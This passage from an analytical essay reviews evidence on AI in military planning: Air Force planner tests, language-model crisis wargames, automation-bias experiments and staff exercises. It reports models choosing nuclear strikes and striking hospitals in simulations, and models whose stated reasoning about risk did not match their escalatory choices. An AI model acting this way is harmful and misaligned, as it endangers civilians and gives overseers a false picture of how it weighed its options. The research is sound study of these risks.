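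Ohlund deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and an hour to solve them under a good deal of pressure. Most of the participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training who had never worked with electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of documents beforehand, including the commander's intent and spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. The people often forgot or misremembered what they had read, but "the computer does not forget," Ohlund said. Because the real performance data are secret, the Air Force used unclassified approximations, which probably made experienced officers' knowledge of their own equipment less useful than usual. A staff that had worked together for a year on familiar problems might do much better than 48%, but DASH-3 didn't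 test one.

The best tool also had help from the company behind it, which had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance so that the program could use it. The figure of less than a minute presumably leaves out this work, which someone would have to repeat in a war as the information changed.

Henley gives no scores for the other tools, and Breaking Defense reports only that at least one tool made fewer errors than the people did. The published comparison is therefore between the best tool and human plans in general. The best tool's score is relevant because an army would buy that tool, but it is hard to tell from a single test how much of its lead was luck.

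The Air Force judged the plans itself. Its account doesn't include scoring criteria or indicate whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. The service is trying to develop this technology, which is a good reason to want outside judges, though it doesn't prove that the Air Force's judges were biased.

The 97% also doesn't show that developers had fixed the weather problem from DASH-2, because the simulation couldn't fully represent weather. The organisers added it by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. Software can plan around an announced closure much more easily than it can recognise, without being told, how a cloud will affect a missile. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, thought some of the machine's outputs were "about 80% solutions", imperfect but a good place to start.

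### Viable plans that nobody should choose

A viable plan is one the force could carry out. According to Ohlund, the software factored in risk, fuel, time limits, the mix of forces and the routes. "Risk" may have included harm to civilians, but nothing in Henley's account indicates that it did.

Suppose the Air Force's judges applied a test like this to the three plans for the town. The artillery plan would pass, because the guns are in range and the road opens with a day to spare. The house-by-house plan would barely pass. The detour would fail, because the food arrives three days late. A tool could therefore score 97% without ever proposing the detour, the plan that does the residents least harm, and an officer who proposed it would lower the average score for humans.

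DASH-3 also couldn't show whether an objective was worth what it would take to achieve, because the organisers had already made that judgement when they set the objectives. It mostly tested what Goldfarb and Lindsay call prediction, such as whether the fuel would last and the jammer would work. Machines did well at this.

Even the saving in time is smaller than it looks, because generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's scheme for producing a plan that a force can execute. If all 13 steps took equally long and software cut the time for one to zero, the whole process would take about 8% less time. The steps surely don't take equally long, and Ohlund's team expects other software to help with the remaining 12. But Ohlund said that none of the tools in the experiment was ready for a planning staff to use.

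Scale AI claims a larger saving, a 36% cut in planning time, for its planning system, Thunderforge. The claim appears in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page on the Defense One website that mentions "real-world results" from the project. A saving of that size would give a brigade staff with 24 hours to plan more than eight and a half extra hours, enough to send someone to look at the market. Scale AI doesn't explain on the page which tasks it timed, how many planners took part or how they had worked before. The figure is plausible, and modest compared with 400 times, but it comes from the company that sells the system.

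### Language models in charge of countries

To study what language models choose, rather than how fast they plan, researchers have often had them play governments in a crisis. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, designed a game that others have since adapted. In each game, one model played all eight nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list that ran from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The games began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, and ran each ten times from each starting point.

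To measure escalation, the researchers sorted the actions into six levels and scored an action at level *x* as 2^*x* − 4. A step towards peace scores −2, business as usual 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and a nuclear attack 60, so it takes 30 steps towards peace to cancel out one nuclear attack. These weights are a human choice, like the points in COA-GPT's simulation, though the researchers also tried other scales.

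All five models escalated at the start, and none became significantly more peaceful over the 14 days. GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26 in the games that began without a conflict. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used nuclear weapons in one or two of every thousand actions, while the standard GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did. A raw version of GPT-4, which had not gone through the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, once explained a nuclear strike with "We have it! Let's use it." It chose nuclear strikes in about 7% of its actions.

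These models are now obsolete, and most of the increases from the first day to the last were not statistically significant. Still, the contrast between the two versions of GPT-4 suggests that much of a model's restraint comes from the company's training. An army that buys a language model gets whatever restraint the company has trained into it, and the next version may have more or less.

Users can also change a model's behaviour. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the game without an initial conflict, using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. When they added a short instruction to think about de-escalation before acting, the average escalation score fell by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and nuclear attacks stopped. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, reduced the score by up to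 48%. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced it by only 8%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

They tested only one model, though they expected it to be hard to control, and their result weakens the claim that language models are inevitably warlike. It is less reassuring about models' judgement, because if a sentence or two can make a model peaceable, another may make it aggressive, perhaps without the writer noticing. A good officer's concern for civilians should not depend on how an order is worded. Elbaum and Panter also describe a separate benchmark of 400 foreign-policy scenarios, in which models acted most aggressively when researchers assigned them the role of the United States or Britain.

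Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that the scoring also ignores whether a nation achieved its aims, so a model that gave everything away would get an excellent score.

### Nuclear crises with a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two players led rival nuclear powers loosely based on those of the Cold War. Every turn, each player assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options, described in words, ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one and told only the side whose choice it had replaced. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against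 itself, for a total of 21 games.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, all except the one in which GPT-5.2 played itself. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the accident rule escalated GPT-5.2's choices, which were a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign.

Eight of the options were concessions, from a minimal one to surrender. No model chose any of them in 21 games, even when it was losing badly. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but the mildest option any of them chose was to return to the starting line.

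Twelve of the games had a deadline, which seems to have greatly changed how GPT-5.2 played. It was restrained without a deadline and lost all four of its games against the other models, but it won six out of eight when there was one. The median of its highest moves rose from 175 to 900 on Payne's scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. The deadlines came as part of particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of other details in those scenarios.

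If deadlines do have this effect, it matters for AI planners, because nearly all military plans have deadlines. A vendor might test a planner on problems without time limits, find that it avoids unnecessary force, and sell it to a brigade that has 72 hours to open a road. For this reason, Payne recommends testing models under different time frames.

The models also produced roughly 780,000 words of reasoning, which bear more directly on the claim that AI lacks judgement. Much of it is perceptive. The models identified opponents' bluffs, raised concerns about their own reputations and recognised that defensive preparations can look like an attack. But they didn't reliably act on this reasoning. In one game Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", but threatened a strategic nuclear strike in the same turn. On the second-to-last turn of another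 game, it was close to victory and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then issued a strategic nuclear threat of its own and won.

The models recognised risks and ran them anyway, which shows that a planner's commentary is poor evidence of how it weighed the options. A busy commander could mistake a paragraph in one of COA-GPT's explanations about the danger to residents near the bridge for careful thought, even if the danger had no influence on which plan came first. This doesn't prove that the models have no judgement, since people also run risks they recognise.

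Some of the aggression came from how Payne set up the game. Every game had to end with a winner, and some scenarios included a warning that a player's opportunity might not come again. Payne also gave the leaders personalities, one of which was unpredictable. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its games that had no deadline by escalating steadily and stopping short of all-out war, so its choices were good by the rules of the game. As in DASH-3, a system can score very well and still make choices that a decent commander would refuse. Payne points out that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and the companies have released newer models since.

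### How people would have played

Neither Payne nor Rivera and colleagues had people play the same games, so it is hard to say whether the models chose worse than people would have. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But he warns against relying too much on that record. It covers only 80 years, and some crises may have ended well through luck.

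A better comparison puts people and models in the same imaginary crisis. Payne cites a 2024 experiment in which Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and models the same confrontation between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the wording of the scenario strongly affected the models. Rivera and colleagues cite research in which people playing crisis games tended to be more cautious than the models in their own study. These comparisons favour people, but they involve older models, and human players face no real consequences in a wargame. The comparisons can't show how a tired and angry staff would choose in a real war.

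### Hospitals, bridges and a list of targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted the game by Rivera and colleagues to measure compliance with the law of war. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 games, controlling all six nations in an air conflict set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. The 30 available actions included strikes on five military targets, five civilian targets (such as a hospital and a refugee camp) and five "dual-use" targets that serve both soldiers and civilians (such as a bridge or a railway station). A strike on a civilian target breaks the rule of distinction, which allows armies to attack only military objectives.

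| Model | Games with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian targets struck per game | Dual-use targets struck per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | about 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Drinkall also estimated the civilian casualties from each type of strike by averaging three past cases. A strike on a bridge counted as 5 casualties and one on a hospital as 210. The average per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a shorter test would have made the models look safer. The choice of model mattered more than the region, which made little difference overall, although Gemini struck 82% more dual-use targets in the Middle East than in the South China Sea. Drinkall concludes that when an army chooses a language model, it also chooses how often the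 system will violate legal limits.

Six nations taking three actions each per turn for 14 turns could take 252 actions in total. If they used all of them, Llama struck a civilian target about once in 73 actions and Gemini about once in 280. Any army should find those rates unacceptable, but they sound less alarming than "two-thirds of games". Half of the options were strikes, which Drinkall concedes may have encouraged aggression. He did not compare the models with human players, and he doesn't claim to predict how models adapted for military use would behave.

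The civilian strikes are still damaging evidence. The list plainly described one target as a hospital and another as a refugee camp, and avoiding them takes very little judgement. When off-the-shelf models fail at this, there is no reason to trust them with harder cases.

The dual-use strikes are harder to interpret. Whether an army may bomb a bridge depends on how the enemy uses it, who is nearby and what else the army could do. In Drinkall's game, a nation could not send a drone to check the bridge, choose a smaller bomb or wait until a nearby market closed. If a model struck 17 dual-use targets, the strikes might have been reckless, or there might have been a lawful reason for each one. The game therefore tests compliance with the ban on attacking civilians but barely tests compliance with the duties in Article 57 that take up most of a planner's time.

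Drinkall describes another kind of test, in which Mavi and colleagues (2025) gave models unlawful orders and measured how often the models refused. He thinks refusals are useful but not enough, because many decisions in war fall between the clearly legal and the clearly illegal. In the town, the AI planner receives an objective, a deadline and a map on which the market quarter is empty. It has nothing to refuse, because nobody orders it to shell a market.

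## Experiments and surveys on people who review AI recommendations

If the map is wrong and the AI planner has no reason to refuse, human review protects the people in the market only if the reviewer can catch the error. Psychologists and political scientists have run experiments on how often people catch such errors.

A reviewer can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice when following it would have been better. An officer who rejects everything the planner produces will never shell the market because of the planner's bad map, but will also ignore a correct warning that stallholders are arriving.

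Rejecting good advice can also kill people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead.

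### Counting the right mistakes

To measure either error, a researcher has to know the right answer and what the person would have said without the machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, therefore asked everyone twice. They surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Each person saw a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided, from the shape of its wings and tail, whether it was friendly or hostile. The person then received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in training.

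People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from the AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI. It was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The results fit that interpretation, but three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index of AI background whose top score was around 0.9, so the rate for the most knowledgeable group is based on relatively few people.

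These percentages include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they aren't rates of automation bias, though they are often taken as such. Many people had good reason to take the advice, since someone who can't tell the aircraft apart loses nothing by taking it. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, people correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, and tossing a coin would have given 2.5.

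Kahn and colleagues counted changes to a right answer separately from changes to a wrong one. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. Both figures are probably too low, because the totals behind them seem to include rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Using a statistical model of only the rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians.

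The paper also reports that cadets rejected good advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, which would make under-reliance far more common than over-reliance. This is hard to believe, because the AI was right in only about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or about 258, so 229 rejections would mean that they turned down almost nine out of ten correct recommendations. More likely, most of them already had the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

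### Soldiers who distrust the machine

*Black Box Warfare*, whose findings appear in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), provides better evidence of aversion. It tested a replica of an AI targeting system in actual military use on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Contrary to widespread fears of automation bias, the experiments found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

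This study had the largest military sample and the most realistic tool in this literature, and it is evidence against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever the AI recommends. It doesn't show that they catch errors, because someone who becomes warier of every AI recommendation as the expected damage rises will block some justified strikes along with some unlawful ones. The participants also knew that nobody would die and that researchers would study their answers, which may have made them more careful than they would be late in a long shift.

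*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian study by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, found neither error. In 2024 the researchers showed participants simulated battlefield scenes and asked whether to shoot, with or without software that labels the people and objects on the screen. In fairly simple scenes, the labels did not significantly improve or worsen participants' decisions. The researchers think this is because participants trusted their own eyes. The brigade commander can't check the AI this way, because nobody in the headquarters can see the market.

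### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Unlike these tests, the three experiments in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) used a language model. The 1,372 participants answered seven questions of a kind where a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. (In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.) Most participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, on each question. Instructions hidden from them made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation.

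In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, participants who had a chatbot opened it on a little over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. They got 71% of the questions right when the chatbot was correct and 32% when it was wrong, compared with 46% for people without a chatbot. They also rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without one, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

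Across all three experiments, people followed 73% of the wrong answers they looked up, which is the source of the widely repeated figure of three in four. That figure covers only the questions on which they chose to ask the chatbot. In the first experiment, people looked up and followed a wrong answer on about 42% of all the questions for which the chatbot had one. Some of them would have made the same mistake unaided, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that most tempts people anyway. The fall in correct answers from 46% to 32% is therefore a better measure of the harm, and it is still a large effect for an optional tool. But the gains when the chatbot was right were bigger than the losses when it was wrong, so people with a chatbot that was wrong half the time scored slightly higher on average than people with none.

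Brittain-Hale and Soldaat write that people in high-stakes work accept demonstrably wrong automated recommendations 60 to 80% of the time. That range would fit the Wharton chatbot results, but it is at least seven times the rate for the West Point cadets. The rate varies too much with the task, the people and the way of counting for a single range to describe it.

### What a deadline does

Shaw and Nave gave about half of the 485 participants in their second experiment 30 seconds per question. Among people working without the chatbot, the share of right answers was 47% with no time limit and 33% with it. In the third experiment, run online with 450 people, they paid some participants 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer and told them immediately whether each answer was right. The table uses the pooled data to show roughly what people did with every 100 wrong answers they got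 from the chatbot.

| Condition | Followed it | Rejected it and got the question right | Rejected it and still got it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, no reward | 76 | 18 | 6 |
| 30 seconds per question | 80 | 6 | 14 |
| Reward and instant feedback | 58 | 37 | 5 |

Gupta (2026), in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion piece in Stanford's student newspaper, writes that the time limit roughly tripled the odds of surrendering to a faulty AI "rather than override it". The paper does report this, but people followed the chatbot about as often with the limit as without it. In the second experiment alone, the rate fell slightly, from 74.6% to 72.3%. The odds tripled because they compare the first two columns of the table, and the figures in the second column fell sharply. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a plausible range from almost no change to a nearly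 tenfold increase.

The deadline mainly took away people's ability to find the right answer after they had rejected the wrong one. It did little to make them more trusting. For a planning staff, this is arguably worse than the excess trust that deadlines are popularly thought to cause, because a commander who distrusts the artillery plan at 0350 still needs a different one by 0400.

### Rewards, explanations and training

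The reward and feedback roughly doubled the rate at which people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers. People also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at judging the chatbot, not just more suspicious of it. Yet most still followed it when it was wrong. They got 46% of the questions right with a faulty chatbot, compared with 64% for rewarded people without one.

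An army would struggle to copy this treatment. Shaw and Nave tested the payments and the feedback together, so their results don't show which of the two worked. Feedback in war is also slow and incomplete. The commander learns about the market only after the shells have landed, and never learns how the detour would have gone.

Explanations had mixed results. In the Israeli experiments, features that explained the system's recommendations reduced aversion and led people to evaluate them more thoughtfully. But the Wharton chatbot explained every answer, and people still believed wrong ones. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that the best remedies get users to check a recommendation independently, while simplistic or mentally taxing explanations can increase misplaced trust. This suggests that an explanation helps when it contains something to check. For example, an officer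 who is told "A drone saw no one in the quarter on Tuesday" can object that the market is on Thursday. The officer would have no evidence to check if told only that "the quarter is assessed as empty with high confidence."

The West Point results suggest that training may help, since cadets take courses on AI and on military decisions. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, while civilians responded almost equally to the two descriptions. Kahn and colleagues call this well-calibrated trust. It would be in ordinary life, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. If officers respond this way to claims of extensive testing, an army depends on the people who write those claims to be accurate.

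It is also unclear how much of the cadets' advantage came from training. They had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly during practice, against 52% for the civilians, and they took the test three years after the civilians did, when AI was far more familiar. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. But background in AI made no measurable difference in that analysis, which doesn't fit well with the view that knowing more about AI protects people. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the training was responsible.

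A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with tools that were constantly accurate than with tools whose accuracy varied. In the aircraft and chatbot experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time, so participants were regularly reminded that it could fail. If an AI planner matched the best tool in the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment, where judges rated 97% of its plans viable, its reviewers would see about 32 viable plans for every unviable one, which would give them good reason to relax.

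### What officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey experiment with officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate senior officers. The officers answered questions about AI systems that differed in several features at once, which let researchers infer which features mattered. This method is called a conjoint survey. Lushenko defined trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. The officers trusted AI for strategic decisions more when its purpose was not lethal, when it was precise, when people kept some control and when there was international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Lushenko mentions a 2025 study in which senior British officers considered largely similar factors.

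Two shorter articles appear to draw on the same research. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), published by the Modern War Institute, describes a test of how nine features affect willingness to "partner" with AI-enhanced technologies on the battlefield. It reports that service members were on the whole doubtful about such partnerships in a hypothetical war with a near-equal opponent. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) adds that officers can approve technologies they don't trust, and calls this a serious problem. If that also happens in a headquarters, a commander's signature on a plan drafted by AI is poor evidence that the commander trusted it.

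The West Point cadets answered simpler questions. They were generally more enthusiastic about AI than the civilians, and more of them found it exciting. But more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI "on balance, is more accurate than humans", by a margin of 7 percentage points, while more civilians agreed than disagreed, by 27 points.

Such answers don't reliably predict behaviour. On a combined index of trust in AI, the cadets scored 0.61 and the civilians 0.59, yet wrong advice misled the cadets less than half as often, and the index didn't predict who would follow wrong advice. In the Wharton experiments, however, people who trusted AI more were much more likely to follow the chatbot's mistakes. The surveys also concern AI systems in general. Researchers seem not to have published answers to more specific questions, such as whether a battalion commander would carry out an attack that an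 AI system had planned, or would want to know that an AI system had planned it.

### From puzzles to planning staffs

Students and online volunteers are probably easier to mislead than a brigade staff. They work alone on unfamiliar puzzles for small rewards, and nobody holds them to account for mistakes. The brigade has 24 hours, and its officers know the town and can ask each other for help. But those officers also face pressures that students and volunteers don't, since they may be short of sleep and may have to contradict a colonel to reject an AI's recommendation.

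People resist bad advice when they can work out the answer for themselves, and this finding seems the most likely to apply to military officers too. In the nine-country survey, people who did well in practice changed their answers less often. In the first Wharton experiment, those who scored higher on a reasoning test followed fewer of the chatbot's mistakes, and the Australian participants ignored labels on things they could see. The intelligence officer who has studied the town for a month has a fair chance of noticing that the market isn't empty. A commander of any rank who knows the town only from the planner's summary has much less to check it against.

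These experiments use questions with known correct answers, such as whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, or what the ball costs in the bat-and-ball problem. Officers reviewing a plan must also judge its balance of harms. That judgment has no known correct answer, so researchers can't count how often officers accept the wrong balance the way they can count missed factual errors.

The aircraft test also covered only errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice. Kahn and colleagues note that it couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alarm. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a related danger, the "triage trap", in which an AI system selects which options people see. This differs from automation bias because the reviewer may judge every visible option well and still never see one that the system left out.

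Organisations can also cause over-reliance even when the individual isn't biased. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, a soldier who follows its bad advice is following procedure. Experiments on individuals and surveys of their attitudes won't detect this.

No one appears to have published a more direct test, which would give experienced staffs a plan written by a language model with a few planted errors, such as wrongly describing a market as empty, and count how many they caught in a day and how many in ten minutes. Other staffs would get the same plan attributed to a human planner, and some would get a plan with no errors, to measure how often they rejected good work.

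## What planning staffs report from exercises and daily use

Officers already plan with language models in staff colleges, on large exercises and in at least one working headquarters, and some of them have published accounts of how it went. Nobody planted errors in their plans, so the accounts can't show how often a staff catches a mistake. But unlike the experiments, they cover whole staffs working for hours or days, with tools that armed forces use, on plans that have no set right answer.

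### A flawed first draft

In *AI Command and Staff* (2026), Wilcox and Metcalf describe a game at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. The players were on a course for officers who staff theatre armies, the headquarters that run land forces across a region. One team had Donovan, Scale AI's planning assistant, which ran the language model GPT-4o on a classified network. Because of earlier trials, the organisers initially discouraged the team from using it. As soon as the rules allowed, the team asked Donovan for a solution and got a plan that looked sound but ignored the limits on resources. The players noticed the flaw after thirty minutes, but one of them still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that this deference delayed the corrections and nearly caused the team to lose.

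The officers found the error but had trouble giving up a plan they had already started to build on. One player's remark is not enough to establish how much of the delay came from faith in the software. People also cling to plans their colleagues drew up, and Wilcox and Metcalf don't describe a team that started from an equally flawed human draft.

The college already knew about some of Donovan's weaknesses. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports on a week-long game in late May. When asked for a movement time, Donovan gave a plausible figure instead of calculating one. It also reasoned poorly about geography and lost track of earlier rounds unless its users managed its memory. The programme that paid for the licences could not pay for further development, so Donovan did not improve.

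Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think a problem through before they consult an AI system, and to stop using it if they lose their grasp of the plan. Busy staffs will find this hard. In *Neocentaur*, published by the Modern War Institute, Wilcox and his colleague William Barry report that an operations officer in an Army division told them that staffs short of people or experience find it easier "to edit than create". But staffs that edit an AI system's draft start with the draft's assumptions.

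### Officers first, software second

A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division worked in the opposite order during an exercise at an Army combat training centre at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Three captains from its staff describe the exercise in a separate article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. The plans officer developed the courses of action by hand, standing at a map with the commander and the operations officer. Twelve hours into one planning cycle, he put on a headset and talked through the defence for twenty minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order, in the format the Army requires.

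The staff also used an AI tool to pull tasks, limits and deadlines from the division's order, and the brigade sent its battalions a complete warning order within an hour. Other tools drafted the mission analysis and updated timelines when the plan changed. The executive officer used one to generate awkward questions for the staff, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. The brigade produced three full orders in about 23 hours each, which left the battalions their two-thirds of the available time.

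The captains say their most important finding was to keep AI in the background during course of action development. This was a rule the staff followed, and nobody tested it by comparing the plans officer's ideas with a machine's. The captains argue that this step depends on imagination, knowledge of the ground and the enemy, and the commander's sense of acceptable risk. That is plausible, but the best tool in the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment outscored human planners at this step, which is also what COA-GPT is meant for. The brigade also kept AI out of setting the commander's intent, accepting risk, authorising fire and signing orders. The captains think officers are commissioned to do these things.

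Their list of errors is more useful than their timings. The tools got unit names wrong, reversed phase lines (lines on the map that coordinate movement), invented control measures that sounded real, and misjudged travel times by thirty to sixty minutes. In the town, a thirty-minute error could put infantry on the bridge while the brigade's own shells were still landing. The section chiefs caught these errors because they treated the output as unchecked, but nobody knows how many others they missed. An officer can check for errors like these against an order or a map, but can't check the weight a plan gives to the people in the market that way.

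The Marine Corps Command and Staff College left its students more freedom. It ran five planning exercises in the 2024–2025 academic year and gave a small number of students a language model in four of them. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) used surveys and the vendor's usage data to find out when the students used the model. They used it mostly early on, especially in mission analysis, when a team is still collecting ideas. Later they tended to ask each other. The few who kept using the tool in later steps reported better answers, perhaps because they had learned to use it or because those who got poor answers had given up.

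Students also used the model more when they were working outside their own field. An Army artillery officer said he was much keener to consult it when the exercise made him a supply or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own specialities, and those who asked the model often found its answers redundant. It is sensible to use a language model more for unfamiliar work, but the people who need its help most are also the least likely to notice when it is wrong. In the experiments on reviewers, people resisted bad advice best when they could work out the answer themselves.

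Chapa and Cantu recommend that planning teams build in checkpoints where they must use AI output, including when they compare courses of action and assess risk. If the team writes down its own view before seeing the output, the output can work like the executive officer's awkward questions. Otherwise, the team may end up defending a draft like Donovan's.

### Nine turns and a fuel shortage

The most favourable account comes from the US Army's Command and General Staff College, where 32 officers war-gamed a campaign in the Indo-Pacific on 12 November 2025, after spending three days developing their courses of action. They used an AI agent that ran on Vantage, an Army data platform. The agent's builders had loaded it with the scenario, doctrine and tables of missile hit probabilities. Each turn, the officers entered what every unit was to do and where, and the agent returned 800 to 1,200 words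 on losses, positions and supplies.

*AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that officers using AI completed nine turns in under three hours, compared with one or two for groups without it, and identified 40% more risks and branches. In the sixth turn, the AI agent flagged a critical fuel shortage at a staging base that the supply planners had not noticed. This is the clearest case in these reports of a tool finding something a staff had missed.

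The officers corrected the agent repeatedly. They raised the enemy's lethality when the agent underestimated missile salvoes, and stopped it from moving supply units that had no orders to move. Earlier versions had lost track of events or favoured the American side too much. For the November game the builders added a map grid, a fixed format for entries and the probability tables. These additions addressed much the same weaknesses that the War College had found in Donovan, so a staff that prepares carefully can apparently work around some of a model's defects.

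Some of the numbers are less impressive than they first appear. The two staff groups completed nine turns "in total", so if they played separately, each completed four or five. DVIDS's *More than a buzzword* compares the nine turns with an average of about two per exercise day in dice-driven games, rather than with groups working for the same three hours. It also claims that hundreds of random iterations inside each turn made the nine turns equivalent to 900. Those iterations show how much luck affects the result of one decision, but they don't test other decisions. The officers checked each result in a huddle of 60 to 90 seconds, which is too short to read a thousand words closely, though they may have done so beforehand.

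The two instructors and four students who wrote the article want AI to become the default in every planning exercise at the college from the 2026–2027 academic year. Three hours of play is weak evidence for that change. A second article about the college's work, *Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, February 2026), already presented that work as a model for the wider Army.

### Plans that hide the choice

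In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, Denzel (2026), a Marine planner at US Forces Japan, reports that his team used language models throughout its campaign planning, mostly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet inside the Maven Smart System. The models tended to produce plans with evenly weighted objectives and long task lists that seemed to cover everything. Denzel has seen staffs treat such recommendations as decisions.

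Denzel argues that better data or more analysis can't fix a plan like this, because someone with authority has to set the priorities, which nobody can discover in data. Suppose the AI planner writes that the brigade will open the road on time, protect the residents and preserve its own strength. That doesn't help a lieutenant who can do only two of the three. The commander has to rank them, much as someone has to set the weights on the forecasts for the three plans. If the commander ranks them openly, other people can hold him or her to the choice. Denzel thinks balanced plans are so comfortable partly because nobody can point to the choice that went wrong.

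Facts affect priorities more than Denzel's formula suggests. If the staff learns that the district has food for two more weeks, the 72-hour deadline matters much less. Language models also don't have to be balanced. Anyone can tell one to put the residents first, and the models in Payne's nuclear crisis games were hardly even-handed. Neither point defeats Denzel's argument, because a model that prints "food first" still has no authority to make a battalion accept casualties for that priority.

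Denzel also found a good use for drafts that take little effort to produce. The staff asks for several plays, each with different priorities, and looks for the point where each one fails. In the town, prioritizing the deadline and the brigade's own losses leads to the artillery plan, which fails at the market. Prioritizing the deadline and the residents leads to a plan to send infantry from house to house, which fails because too many soldiers die. A third plan spares everyone in the town by taking the detour, but fails in the district, where people wait three more days for food. Comparing these plans lets the commander see what the choice is, which three versions of the artillery plan would not have done.

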